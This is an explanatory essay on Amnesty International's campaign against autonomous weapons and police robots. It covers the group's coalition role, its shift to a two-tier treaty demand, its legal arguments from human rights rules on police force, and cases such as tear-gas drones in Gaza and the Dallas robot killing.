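# Amnesty International's campaign against autonomous weapons and police robots

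## Amnesty's role in Stop Killer Robots and what it asks for

Amnesty International is a human rights organisation with more than 10 million supporters, funded mainly by membership fees and public donations. Since 2013 it has taken part in an international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems, which opponents call killer robots. It does so as a member of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and sits on the coalition's steering committee. Most of the debate about these weapons concerns armies, but Amnesty's campaign also covers police forces, and weapons meant to incapacitate people as well as those meant to kill.

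### Basic terms

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects a target and applies force to it without any further human decision. Its software compares what its sensors detect with a stored target profile, and the system attacks when the two match. A remote-controlled weapon can look the same and may even fly itself, but a human operator aims and fires it from a distance. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), Amnesty International excluded the drones that the United States used for strikes in Pakistan from its definition because people supervise and directly control them. The same weapon can sometimes operate either way. The Russian KUB-BLA is a loitering munition, a small drone that searches for a target and then explodes into it. It takes its directions from an operator over a video link or, reportedly, from an onboard guidance system. It works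 as an autonomous weapon only when it attacks based on its own sensors, without human approval, as Stop Killer Robots notes in *The story so far*, its chronology of the campaign.

Campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. They mean that a person should decide on each use of force, with enough understanding, judgement and power to intervene. The British NGO Article 36 coined the phrase, and it has no agreed legal definition, so governments can endorse the principle while disagreeing about which weapons satisfy it. Amnesty calls weapons such as tear gas, rubber bullets and electric-shock devices "less-lethal" rather than using the older term "non-lethal", because they sometimes kill.

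The law on using any of these weapons depends on whether they are used in armed conflict or in policing. In armed conflict, international humanitarian law requires fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians, take precautions against harming civilians and weigh that harm against the military gain. International human rights law, which governs how states must treat people, applies at all times, but in war humanitarian law generally determines which killings are arbitrary. In policing, human rights law applies alone, as Amnesty International (2014) reminded the UN Human Rights Council. A soldier in an armed conflict may therefore lawfully shoot an enemy combatant who threatens nobody at that moment, while a police officer may use lethal force only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

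Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The treaty also excludes riots and other disturbances that fall short of armed conflict, so a CCW agreement would not cover ordinary policing. Amnesty listed this gap first among the five issues in its 2015 briefing.

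### The coalition and Amnesty's seat

Seven NGOs agreed in New York in October 2012 to form the coalition and launched it in London in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch, which had led campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, coordinated it until 2021. The coalition had no dedicated staff for its first five years, according to its *Report on Activities 2018* (2021), and was not a legal entity. It is now a registered association in Geneva with an executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, and a small team that works remotely from several countries.

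A steering committee runs the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Under the campaign's *Terms of Reference* (2018), the committee plans strategy, develops policy, admits new member NGOs, oversees the staff, and approves the budget and anything the campaign publishes in its own name. It also appoints its own members. They try to reach consensus and decide by simple majority if they can't. When they decide by email, members who don't reply are counted as agreeing. In 2018 they aimed to meet in person twice a year and agreed to hold a teleconference every six weeks. Organisations on the committee aren't paid for serving, and the committee may ask one that misses more than three meetings in a row to step down. Companies and governments could endorse the call for a ban but could not join the campaign.

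A seat on the committee therefore gives Amnesty one vote among several on what the coalition demands. The committee had eleven members in 2018 and nine after the governance change reported in Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* now lists twelve. The detailed rules may have changed too, since the coalition now supplies its terms of reference only on request.

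Amnesty divides its work on killer robots among the Arms Control, Security Trade and Human Rights team at its International Secretariat, Amnesty Tech, which deals with technology and human rights, and its national sections. The coalition has described this arrangement in the same words since the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018), so the description may be out of date. Rasha Abdul-Rahim represented Amnesty on the committee in 2018, and Matt Mahmoudi, who researches artificial intelligence and human rights at Amnesty, has explained the issue in a video for Stop Killer Robots. The national sections adapt the campaign to their own countries. Amnesty International UK (2020) asked its student groups to press their universities to promise publicly not to help develop killer robots, and Amnesty International USA included support for treaty negotiations in a brief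 for the 2020 elections.

Accounts differ on when Amnesty joined. Stop Killer Robots calls it a co-founder and "part of our story from the beginning", and Amnesty has described itself as a founding member, for example in *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023). But the launch notice, Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), lists the nine NGOs then on the steering committee, and Amnesty is not one of them. Amnesty is also not among the seven founders that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots named a few months later in *Our first year of campaigning*.

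Amnesty had joined by November 2013, when Amnesty International UK's *States take first step towards curbing the threat of killer robots* counted it among the campaign's British members. It may have been involved earlier, because 33 NGOs attended a conference on the eve of the London launch and the notice does not name them all. Calling Amnesty a "founding member" is fair if the term means an organisation that joined in the first year or so, but "co-founder", meaning one that set the campaign up, does not fit the 2013 records.

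Amnesty joined the steering committee of Stop Killer Robots between the end of 2013 and October 2018. The 2018 terms of reference give the number of committee members as ten but list eleven, made up of the nine from 2013 plus Amnesty and the Latin American network SEHLAC. One of the two may have joined so recently that the number had not been updated, but it could equally be a mistake.

### The treaty Amnesty wants

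Amnesty set out its present demand in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024). It asks for a legally binding treaty with four elements:

- A ban on developing, producing, using or trading in systems that by their nature cannot operate under meaningful human control. Amnesty's argument points towards machines that adapt to their surroundings as they go, since their users could not predict what they would do.
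- A ban on "anti-personnel" autonomous weapons, meaning systems that the presence of a human being is meant to trigger, or that use human characteristics to recognise a target. A drone programmed to attack anything that gives off body heat would be illegal under this clause, even if its commander understood exactly how it worked.
- Regulation of all other autonomous weapons. Missile defence is the usual example: the system detects an incoming missile and can fire at it without waiting for a separate order.
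- A positive obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. This would also catch the careless use of a weapon that its users could have controlled.

Lawyers and diplomats call such a treaty two-tier, because it prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. In *This is Real Life, Not Science Fiction*, Sabeh (2025) explained the reasoning on behalf of Amnesty's US section. She wrote that existing missile defence systems and loitering munitions do not necessarily lack meaningful human control, but need rules that limit how they operate and let people reliably predict the results. She thought such rules could not remedy the problems with weapons aimed at people, because algorithms that sort people carry over the biases of their training data, and killing people by sensor reduces them to objects. She added that the law requires an accountable human to make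 the decision, an argument that Amnesty has developed in most detail for the police.

Amnesty's demand on policing depends entirely on the anti-personnel ban. Police officers use weapons almost exclusively against people, so the ban would remove autonomous weapons, including less-lethal ones, from law enforcement without any clause about the police. Governments have been slowest to take up this part of the coalition's demands. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained that states at the CCW had still not addressed anti-personnel systems, although their draft text held useful elements on human control. A treaty based on that draft could satisfy much of the coalition's case about warfare without meeting Amnesty's demand on policing.

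Whether a weapon is "anti-personnel" depends on what its sensors look for. Read literally, Amnesty's clauses would prohibit a loitering munition that recognised crew members, but only regulate one that homed in on their radar equipment or armoured vehicle, even though it would also kill the crew. This distinction is workable because an inspector could in principle check a weapon's target profile, but it does not correspond to the number of people killed.

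Amnesty's demand in 2014 and 2015 was simpler. It called for a ban on the development, transfer, deployment and use of autonomous weapons, expressly including less-lethal systems. The 2015 briefing called the ban "pre-emptive" because it was meant to take effect before the weapons spread. As a fallback, Amnesty supported the moratorium proposed in 2013 by Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. It was still asking for a "total ban" in August 2018, in Amnesty International's *UN: Decisive action needed to ban killer robots*, and for a law "to ban autonomous weapons systems" in November 2021, in Amnesty International UK's *Killer robots*. By February 2023 it was asking for "binding international legal controls", and the April 2024 submission to the Secretary-General set out both tiers in full.

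Neither that submission nor Sabeh's article explains why Amnesty moved from the one demand to the other. The coalition also called for a comprehensive ban when it launched, and it now asks for prohibitions and regulations in nearly the same terms as Amnesty, as Digital Watch's *Stop Killer Robots* sets out. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed combining the two in 2021, and 70 states endorsed the same approach at the UN General Assembly in 2022. The campaign needed governments as allies, and many of them already supported this approach, which is probably a large part of why Amnesty changed its demand.

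Part of the difference also comes from a change in definition. In 2015 Amnesty defined "autonomous" weapons as those capable of selecting targets and attacking without effective or meaningful human control. Under that definition, a well-supervised missile defence system was not autonomous, so a ban on all autonomous weapons would not have covered it. The 2024 definition covers weapons that detect a target and apply force to it in response to sensor inputs, without an immediate human command. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) contains a very similar definition. Missile defence systems meet the 2024 definition, so a total ban would now outlaw equipment that armed forces already rely on.

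The new demand is stricter than the old one in that it rules out anti-personnel systems however much control their users claim to have. It is looser on weapons that can operate with or without meaningful human control. Armies could build and own these weapons, and the treaty would depend on their users to maintain that control.

### The petition and the filter

Amnesty and the coalition launched a joint petition in November 2021, shortly before a CCW review conference that was due to decide on the next stage of the talks. The petition called on governments to support negotiations for a new law. They also released "Escape the Scan", an augmented-reality filter for Instagram and Facebook that imitated parts of weapons then in development, such as facial recognition and movement sensors. A large interactive version stood for two weeks in the Westfield Stratford City shopping centre in east London.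 Verity Coyle, Amnesty's adviser on military, security and policing matters, said the filter was meant to "give people an idea of what killer robots could soon be capable of".

Within weeks the two organisations handed the petition to the president of the review conference in Geneva. It had more than 17,000 signatures, according to *Crucial UN meeting on killer robots as Reith Lectures highlight growing concern* by UNA-UK, the United Nations Association in Britain, which hosts the coalition's British chapter. Signatures have since come from more than 102 countries, but the total has grown slowly. In June 2026 the counter on the Stop Killer Robots home page showed "20,000+". Even allowing for rounding, most people who signed seem to have done so in the first month or two, and the total equals about 0.2 per cent of Amnesty's own supporters. Opposition to the weapons is much more common than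 signing the petition. In a December 2018 poll by the market research company Ipsos for the coalition, 61 per cent of respondents across 26 countries opposed the use of fully autonomous weapons.

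## Why Amnesty says autonomous weapons cannot meet the rules on police use of force

Amnesty International's case against police use of autonomous weapons rests mostly on law that already binds states. Amnesty set out the case in its April 2015 briefing, published as diplomats met in Geneva for a second round of talks. It argued that human rights law lets the police use force only after making certain judgements about the person they face. Amnesty said a machine without meaningful human control cannot make those judgements, and nobody could properly be held accountable for what it did, so any police use of it would be unlawful. The law on police force is largely settled, so the disagreement is about what machines can do and who can be held accountable for them.

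### From the right to life to the rules on force

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty in this field, forbids states to take life arbitrarily, and states cannot suspend that rule in an emergency. The treaty also protects the security of the person. The Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the treaty, reads this as protection against deliberate injury, whether or not the victim is in custody. Torture and other ill-treatment are unlawful everywhere, including in war. Using a weapon can therefore violate human rights even if nobody is killed.

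Amnesty International drew three tests from these rights. Force must have a basis in law and serve a legitimate objective (legality). It must be the mildest means likely to achieve that objective (necessity). The harm it causes must not outweigh the objective (proportionality), so the police may not shoot a fleeing shoplifter, even if nothing else would stop him.

More detailed rules stand in the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which a UN congress on crime prevention adopted in Havana. Amnesty relied mainly on five of the 26 principles:

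- Principle 3 tells governments to evaluate "non-lethal incapacitating weapons" carefully, so as not to endanger bystanders, and to control their use.
- Principle 4 requires officers to try non-violent means first, as far as possible.
- Principle 9 limits firearms to situations of grave danger to life or limb.
- Principle 20 asks for training in ethics, crowd behaviour, persuasion, negotiation and mediation.
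- Principle 22 requires reports on serious incidents and an independent review.

The principles are not a treaty, and their preamble asks governments only to respect them and take them into account. Amnesty holds that at least Principle 9 reflects binding law. The Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* supports this view, noting that many of the key norms are widely regarded as binding.

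The principles address human officers, but Amnesty assumed that an autonomous weapon would itself have to determine whether force was necessary. A defender of these weapons could say that whoever switches the machine on has already made that judgement, as an officer does when firing a rifle. Amnesty's assumption is sound for policing, because the facts that decide whether force is necessary often arise after the machine is switched on. The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* describes a duty under human rights law to "individuate" force, meaning to justify it against each particular person. Humanitarian law, by contrast, leaves some room for killing people as members of a category, such as enemy combatants.

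### An illustration: a person with a knife

Suppose that police find a man in a shopping street, shouting and holding a kitchen knife. Before an officer may shoot him in defence of others, Principle 9 calls for several judgements:

- Does anyone face death or serious injury? The man may be threatening passers-by, or only himself.
- Is the threat imminent? He may be on the far side of a parked van, but a few steps could change that.
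- Is he the person who poses it? He may have just taken the knife from an attacker.
- Would something less extreme be enough, such as talking, moving people away, a shield or an electric-shock device?
- If the shot is meant to kill, is it strictly unavoidable in order to protect life?

Under Principle 9, officers may also use firearms to arrest someone or prevent an escape, but only if the person presents the same kind of danger. Principle 10 requires officers to identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time to obey it, unless that would be dangerous or pointless.

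Amnesty International held that a machine without meaningful human control could not lawfully make any of the judgements under Principle 9. To judge the threat and its source, the machine would have to understand what people intend. To find a milder solution, it would need empathy, negotiating skill, a choice of equipment and a way to call for help. Amnesty also said that nobody should ever delegate the decision to kill, regardless of a machine's ability. It was less certain about ability in some passages than in others, calling compliance "not possible" in one and "improbable" in another.

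A robot that replaces a police officer has no life of its own to defend. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) reasoned that lethal force would therefore be unnecessary unless the suspect endangered somebody else nearby. Saxon wrote that if an autonomous weapon could reduce the need for lethal force, human rights law should require the police to use it. However, Saxon thought that machines in 2016 could not make the judgements involved, and wanted people to keep making decisions that involve weighing competing values even after machines improved.

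This is a serious argument for using police robots, but a weak one for making them autonomous. A commentary on the blog Duck of Minerva makes the same point about robots with human operators, who feel no pressure to shoot first because they are somewhere else. So a remote-controlled robot could spare the man with the knife just as well. Amnesty had asked what need police have that only an autonomous weapon could meet. The most likely answers are the need for speed and the need to keep working when a radio link is lost, and neither matters much in a standoff that officers are trying to slow down.

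### Why less-lethal weapons are included

By 2015 several companies were making robots that could fire tear gas, plastic bullets or electric-shock darts under human control. A ban on lethal autonomous weapons alone would have left the police free to buy autonomous versions of these robots. Amnesty International objected that such weapons can also kill and must meet the same tests of necessity and proportionality as any other force. It read Principle 4 of the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms as requiring a graduated response, in which officers choose the least harmful means likely to work and the time and place that carry the least risk. Afterwards, officers must get medical help to the injured and tell their relatives.

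The label "less lethal" can itself encourage misuse. Heyns, the UN expert who had proposed a moratorium in 2013, warned the General Assembly a year later that officials might cite it instead of assessing whether the force was excessive, as Common Dreams' *Police Use of Drones May Threaten Human Rights* (2014) reported.

Amnesty also feared that police would use force more often if robots made operations cheaper and safer to launch. A robot cannot refuse an order, which would suit a government that wanted to break up demonstrations. Principle 25 of the UN Basic Principles protects officers from punishment if they refuse to use unlawful force, but this safeguard has no effect when the police send a robot instead.

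### Who would answer for a death

Principle 22 requires a prompt, detailed report on any death or serious injury, and Principle 24 makes superiors responsible if they knew or should have known of unlawful force and did not do all they could to stop it. Amnesty International argued that a court cannot punish a machine, and that the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander could not reasonably foresee how it would act in the countless situations it might encounter. A superior without effective oversight could not prevent the machine's unlawful acts or discipline it afterwards. Amnesty said victims and their families would lose their right to a remedy, which includes compensation and guarantees that the violation will not recur.

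Amnesty cited its 2013 report on US drone strikes in Pakistan as a precedent. The drones had human operators, so there was a clear line of responsibility. Yet the US government kept the strikes secret and refused to explain the legal basis for individual attacks. Amnesty called repeatedly for independent investigations and, as of April 2015, had seen none. It blamed this partly on the distance between the people who decide on a strike and its victims, and argued that autonomy would add to that distance.

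The Pakistan cases are a weaker precedent than they appear because they do not show that removing human control would have made the outcome worse. Investigators could have identified the people who ordered the strikes, but the government chose not to let them. This is good evidence that human control does not guarantee accountability.

Amnesty's conclusion that accountability would be "impossible" is also too strong. A state can owe compensation for what its weapons do even if no individual is guilty of a crime. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) lists scholars who have tried to close the accountability gap, including Magdalena Pacholska, who argues that states are responsible for the acts of autonomous weapons, and Rebecca Crootof, who has proposed a regime of "war torts" for the harm they do. An officer who released a weapon knowing that nobody could predict its behaviour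 might be at fault just for releasing it. Human Rights Watch accepts that courts could probably convict someone who used a machine clearly intending to kill unlawfully.

If an autonomous weapon causes a death that nobody intended or foresaw, criminal law may hold no one responsible, and a civil claim may fail too. Human Rights Watch points out that US law shields contractors from many claims over military equipment and combat, although a supplier to a city police force might not have the same protection. The size of this gap in responsibility depends on how predictable the weapon is, so the argument about accountability is partly technical.

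### The 2015 forecast and AI in 2026

In 2015, Amnesty International expected weapons capable of fully autonomous operation fairly soon, but thought it "extremely unlikely" that anyone would be able to program them to police lawfully in the foreseeable future. It described persuading people, mediating and understanding crowds as human skills that nobody could automate.

Much of the second forecast has turned out to be wrong. AI models in 2026 hold fluent conversations, adjust to what the other person says, interpret images and speech, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. An engineer could connect one to a camera and a loudspeaker and have it try to talk the man into putting down his knife. In 2025 Human Rights Watch still wrote that there was "little prospect" of a machine defusing a standoff as a person could, but this already looks doubtful.

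A machine that converses well may still be unable to use force lawfully. Police would need it to judge correctly within seconds, while moving, when people are frightened or trying to deceive it. Rare cases matter most, and a machine can perform well on average but still fail in them. Human Rights Watch describes a test in which an AI model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. Given more data, the model made the same mistake with greater confidence. Current models might behave differently, but the result shows why developers cannot assume that more training will remove such errors.

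Amnesty's position can still hold even though the forecast failed, because it put the burden of proof on governments. A state that wants such a weapon should first demonstrate that each specific use would be lawful in real operating conditions. The Human Rights Committee took a similar position in 2019, in its General Comment 36 on the right to life. It said that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement should not be put into operation unless it has been established that their use conforms with that right. On this view, better AI makes the proof easier to supply, but states must still supply it.

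The table below separates the claims in the briefing by how much they depend on technology.

| Claim | Does it depend on what machines can do? |
|---|---|
| A machine cannot judge threat, necessity and proportionality | Yes, entirely |
| It cannot persuade, negotiate or calm people down | Yes, and this has aged worst |
| Nobody could foresee its acts and answer for them | Partly: a more predictable machine narrows the gap |
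| People could not surrender to it | Partly: a machine might recognise raised hands, but nobody could appeal to its mercy |
| Killing by machine violates human dignity | No |

### Dignity and the freedom not to shoot

Amnesty gave dignity only a few lines in 2015, but the argument becomes more important as machines improve. Human Rights Watch states it in full, arguing that dignity depends on how the decision to kill is made, so a machine that never made an error would still violate it. A machine cannot understand the value of a life, has no compassion to restrain it, and treats a person as a set of data points. Heyns wrote in 2017, as quoted by Shany and Shereshevsky, that the target of such a weapon "is reduced to being an object that has to be destroyed".

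Critics doubt that the process matters so much. The paper *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* proposes that a weapon shows basic respect if it behaves just as a responsible combatant would, but leaves open whether any machine could. Heller (2023) challenged all objections that rest on machines not being human. Heller argued that anyone who counts the times a soldier's compassion saved a life must also count the times a soldier without compassion deliberately killed a civilian.

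Shany and Shereshevsky try to answer this criticism by granting that autonomous weapons may obey the law better than people do. They accept that programmers and commanders are human too, but argue that only a person at the scene can decide not to shoot. Their example is George Orwell, who in the Spanish Civil War declined to fire at an enemy soldier running half-dressed along a trench and holding up his trousers. The laws of war allowed Orwell to shoot but did not require it. A machine that applied force whenever the law allowed would remove the freedom to hold fire.

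The argument fits war better than policing. A police officer would have had no right to shoot Orwell's soldier. When Principle 9 does permit a lethal shot, someone's life usually depends on it, so sparing the attacker may mean the victim dies. The freedom to hold back matters more with less-lethal force, which the law often permits but seldom requires. An officer may be entitled to use pepper spray on a man who resists arrest and still decide to give him another minute. This gives Amnesty a further reason to cover less-lethal weapons, though it did not use this reason in 2015.

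### What Human Rights Watch added in 2025

The 2015 briefing drew on Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), the first detailed report on autonomous weapons in law enforcement. That report covered dignity, the right to life and the right to a remedy. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch added peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy.

The addition on assembly has the firmest legal basis. Protesters may wear masks or carry mock weapons, and a peaceful march may contain a few violent people or meet violent opponents. The police must tell peaceful people from violent ones, and may not fire indiscriminately into a crowd. In its General Comment 37 of 2020, the Human Rights Committee said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly. Amnesty had mentioned protests only briefly in 2015, five years before the comment.

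On discrimination, Human Rights Watch cites a 2018 study of three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Each was wrong about at most 0.8 per cent of light-skinned men. One was wrong about more than 20 per cent of darker-skinned women, and the other two about more than 34 per cent. Because of the study's age, these figures are weak evidence about current systems. The section on disability describes problems that better face recognition would not solve. A deaf person may not respond to a spoken order, and a machine may mistake a metal cane for a gun.

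The privacy argument concerns the weapon's development. Developers would need large amounts of data about people to train it, and Human Rights Watch expects them to collect that data through mass surveillance. This is the weakest of the three additions. It applies only to weapons trained on personal data, and it is partly circular, since one reason given for calling the surveillance unjustified is that the resulting weapon would violate other rights.

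### Existing law and weapons reviews

The United States does not accept that new laws are needed. Dawn reported that a Pentagon spokesperson said in May 2025, "We have not been convinced that existing law is insufficient", and added that autonomous weapons might endanger civilians less than conventional ones. Patrick Wilcken, who researches military, security and policing issues at Amnesty, told the same reporters that the technology was moving so fast that only a binding treaty would clarify the rules.

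Several scholars take a position close to the Pentagon's. Eric Talbot Jensen argues that humanitarian law does not require direct human control over weapons. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argue that machines may eventually distinguish between targets better than people do. Shany and Shereshevsky, who cite them, agree that it is hard to find a current ban on autonomous weapons in humanitarian law. They see a firmer basis for requiring human control in human rights law, but would prefer states to write specific rules, because stretching general principles could make the laws of war less certain.

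The Pentagon's claim about civilians has little relevance to policing. A more precise weapon may hit more combatants and fewer bystanders in war, but a person the police aim at is still protected from attack, and the law allows force only when it is necessary.

If autonomous weapons cannot comply with human rights law, as Amnesty argues, that law already forbids the police to use them, and a treaty might seem unnecessary. The best answer is that the use of force is mostly judged case by case under human rights law, often after somebody has been hurt. A treaty could stop companies from making and selling the weapons, and victims would not have to prove in court each time that the weapons cannot comply with the law.

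Some governments have suggested that legal reviews of new weapons are enough. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Amnesty International replied that the article does not explain how to carry out a review, that few countries were known to have a formal procedure, and that those that did published little. Above all, the reviews concern warfare, and the law treats some weapons differently in policing. Armies may not use tear gas or expanding bullets in armed conflict, but police may sometimes use both. Principle 3 requires an evaluation only of less-lethal police weapons.

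Better reviews than the existing ones could meet most of these objections. Amnesty wanted an independent expert body to test any autonomous weapon if states would not ban them. According to Saxon, Heyns suggested in 2014 that the police might need a review procedure like the one in Article 36. An expert body could reject a weapon that performed badly, but would have more trouble approving a weapon, because it could test only a sample of the situations the weapon would encounter on the street.

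### The comparison with human officers

Police officers also shoot people unlawfully and discriminate. If a machine did so less often, keeping human officers would lead to more deaths. The law review article *Policing Police Robots* suggests that robots could reduce the danger to officers and might also reduce injuries to suspects. Human Rights Watch replies that people uphold the rights of others every day, and can understand and face the consequences when they fail to, whereas the defects of machines are built in. This is a fair point about responsibility but an incomplete one about safety, because it compares the machine with an officer who behaves well. A person deciding which to trust would want to know how often each gets it wrong.

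Even a low error rate would not make policing fair. Asaro points out in *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?* that the police would probably send robots where past records show the most calls and encounters, and so disproportionately to poor and minority neighbourhoods. More patrols there would produce more arrests, and the new records would seem to justify still more patrols. This could happen even if the robots treated each person without bias. Amnesty likewise expected the police to deploy robots in deprived areas where people already had bad experiences of policing. It thought that residents who could not reason with a robot would trust the police even less.

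## Armed robots in policing: what exists and what Amnesty says about it

Police and soldiers have used armed robots and drones against crowds and suspects, and in the best-documented cases a person decided to fire. Because these machines are remote-controlled, the treaty on autonomous weapons that Amnesty wants would not cover them, but Amnesty's demands on police equipment in general would.

### The seven systems in the 2015 briefing

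Amnesty International listed seven products in 2015 as a sample of existing "semi-autonomous" weapons.

| System, maker and country | What it could carry | Control, as described in the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowHawk drone, Vanguard Defense Industries, US | Grenade launchers or a shotgun; reportedly also a Taser projectile | Flight electronics with a semi-autonomous and a fully autonomous function |
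| RiotBot, TechnoRobot, Spain | Pepper-ball launchers | No details |
| V-series launcher, Combined Systems, US | Banks of 10, 20 or 30 tubes for 40 mm "non-lethal" rounds | No details; the maker showed it on an unmanned vehicle |
| Guardium ground vehicle, G-NIUS, Israel | Lethal and less-lethal weapons | Drives programmed border patrols and reacts to unexpected events by itself; people operate the weapons remotely |
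| FireStorm Fury, MetalStorm, US | Multi-barrelled gun for lethal and less-lethal rounds | A crew on the spot or a remote operator |
| Lynx robot, Jordan Electronic Logistics Support, Jordan | Rifle, machine guns, rocket-propelled grenades | Remote guidance or a predefined mission |
| AB2K dispenser, MSI Delivery Systems, US | Tear gas or pepper spray | Remote operation from up to four miles away |

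Amnesty wrote that people directly controlled targeting and firing in these systems. The machines were autonomous mostly in driving and flying. Yet in the briefing's conclusion, Amnesty named the ShadowHawk as a police weapon with "fully autonomous functions". Those functions were part of the drone's flight electronics, so they are not evidence that it could choose whom to shoot.

Most of the table comes from marketing material. Amnesty used brochures from Milipol, a police and security trade fair, in 2009 and from DSEi, a London arms fair, in 2013, and consulted makers' websites in March 2015. These sources show which customers the companies hoped for. TechnoRobot, for example, proposed its RiotBot for riots, prisons and police round-ups, but marketing material cannot show whether anyone bought the robot, whether it worked or whom it injured.

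The table names only one police customer, the sheriff's office of Montgomery County, Texas. The office unveiled a ShadowHawk in 2011, at first for surveillance, although the maker's website said the armed systems were not available to police. The Lynx is weak evidence about policing because its maker designed it for military tasks. The Guardium entered service with the Israeli army on the Gaza border. MetalStorm's Australian parent company entered voluntary administration, a form of insolvency, in 2012, three years before the briefing listed its gun.

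Amnesty International's *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk*, the statement that launched the briefing, added that some of the police robots under development "fire automatically when touched". Nothing in the table fits that description. Such a robot, though crude, would be closer to an autonomous weapon than a drone that flies itself is, because a sensor would trigger the force without a person deciding at that moment.

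The statement also said there was "just a small leap" from products on the market to killer robots. This is fair in engineering terms, because a robot with a camera and an electronic trigger needs only target-selection software linked to both. The briefing went further and said that full autonomy was "only a matter of time", but the brochures it collected are not enough to establish that.

### Tear-gas drones in Gaza

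In March 2018 the Lebanese channel al-Mayadeen broadcast footage of dozens of Palestinians running from an Israeli drone dropping tear gas near the Gaza fence, as DroneDJ's *Israel is using drones to drop tear gas on Gaza protesters* (2018) reported. Calcalist's *Israel Used Drones to Drop Tear Gas on Gaza Protesters* cites an AFP report that a drone dropped about ten canisters from 10 to 20 metres at a later Friday protest; a canister that falls 20 metres hits the ground or a person at roughly 70 kilometres an hour.

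Drones could in principle make tear gas safer. A spokesman for the Omega Research Foundation, which studies the trade in police and military equipment, told Middle East Eye that a drone can hover at a safe height and target individuals who pose a threat. The grenade launchers that Israeli forces otherwise used were not very accurate. But footage from the protests in May appeared to show canisters falling from so high that they were hard to aim and more likely to cause head injuries. The Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq reported that on 4 May gas reached field medical points and injured paramedics who were treating the wounded. It blamed the amount of gas fired and the use of drones to drop canisters on the protest camps.

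Amnesty's criticism that spring centred on soldiers' firearms, which were a far greater danger to the protesters than drones. Its *Israeli forces must end the use of excessive force* (2018) cited reports that soldiers had unlawfully used firearms and other excessive force against unarmed protesters. It called for independent investigations after 26 Palestinians had died and some 3,078 had been injured on two Fridays.

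In discussing the rifles, Amnesty International (2018) found it hard to believe that stones thrown towards the fence were an imminent danger to the lives of soldiers "protected by snipers, tanks and drones". This argument also applies to robots, because people who use force have a weaker claim to self-defence when they are safer.

### The weapon at the Hebron checkpoint

In September 2022 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the army had installed a remote-controlled weapon at a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. The Israeli company Smart Shooter made it. The weapon could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, and it alarmed Palestinians living on the street, according to The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022).

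The army said it was examining remote control for approved means of crowd dispersal, and that this did not include live fire. Vice's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank*, which carried the statement, also described a Smart Shooter rifle attachment that makes up for a soldier's "inability or unwillingness to aim". A soldier using such a device still decides whether to shoot, but the device helps with the aiming.

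Human Rights Watch's *Palestinian Forum Highlights Threats of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) mentions a similar installation in Bethlehem and groups the turrets with surveillance, drones and loitering munitions as "digital dehumanization". About seven months after Haaretz reported on the Hebron weapon, Amnesty International published *Automated Apartheid* (2023), a long report on surveillance in the city. The report cites the Haaretz article in a footnote to a passage on tracking software, but it makes no finding about the weapon and does not mention it in its recommendations.

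### Dallas, San Francisco and what followed

In July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, killed five police officers in Dallas and took cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation failed, officers sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives and detonated them, killing him. It was the first known case of US police killing someone with a robot. Police chief David Brown approved the plan and said the alternatives would have exposed officers to grave danger. A grand jury declined to charge the officers.

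People made every decision in Dallas, so the ordinary legal test under Principle 9 applies, which is whether the killing was strictly unavoidable. Johnson was armed and had already killed, but he was cornered. The answer depends more on whether officers could have waited, or sent the robot in with something less deadly, than on the fact that they used a robot.

In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would do. Only a few senior officers could authorise it. The police said they had no plans to arm robots with guns but might equip them with explosives. A week later, after public protests, the board reversed its decision and barred lethal use for the time being.

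The reversal concerned only deadly force. Similarly, a 2015 North Dakota law prohibits lethal weapons on police drones but not less-lethal ones. Companies have kept trying to sell drones with less-lethal weapons. Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a Taser drone for schools in June 2022 and paused the project within days, when most of its ethics board resigned. In 2025 Florida funded a school trial of drones from the Texas company Campus Guardian Angel, whose remote pilots can use pepper spray against an attacker. Amnesty has insisted since 2015 that rules on robotic weapons must cover less-lethal force, and these examples support that position.

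### What Amnesty asks for instead

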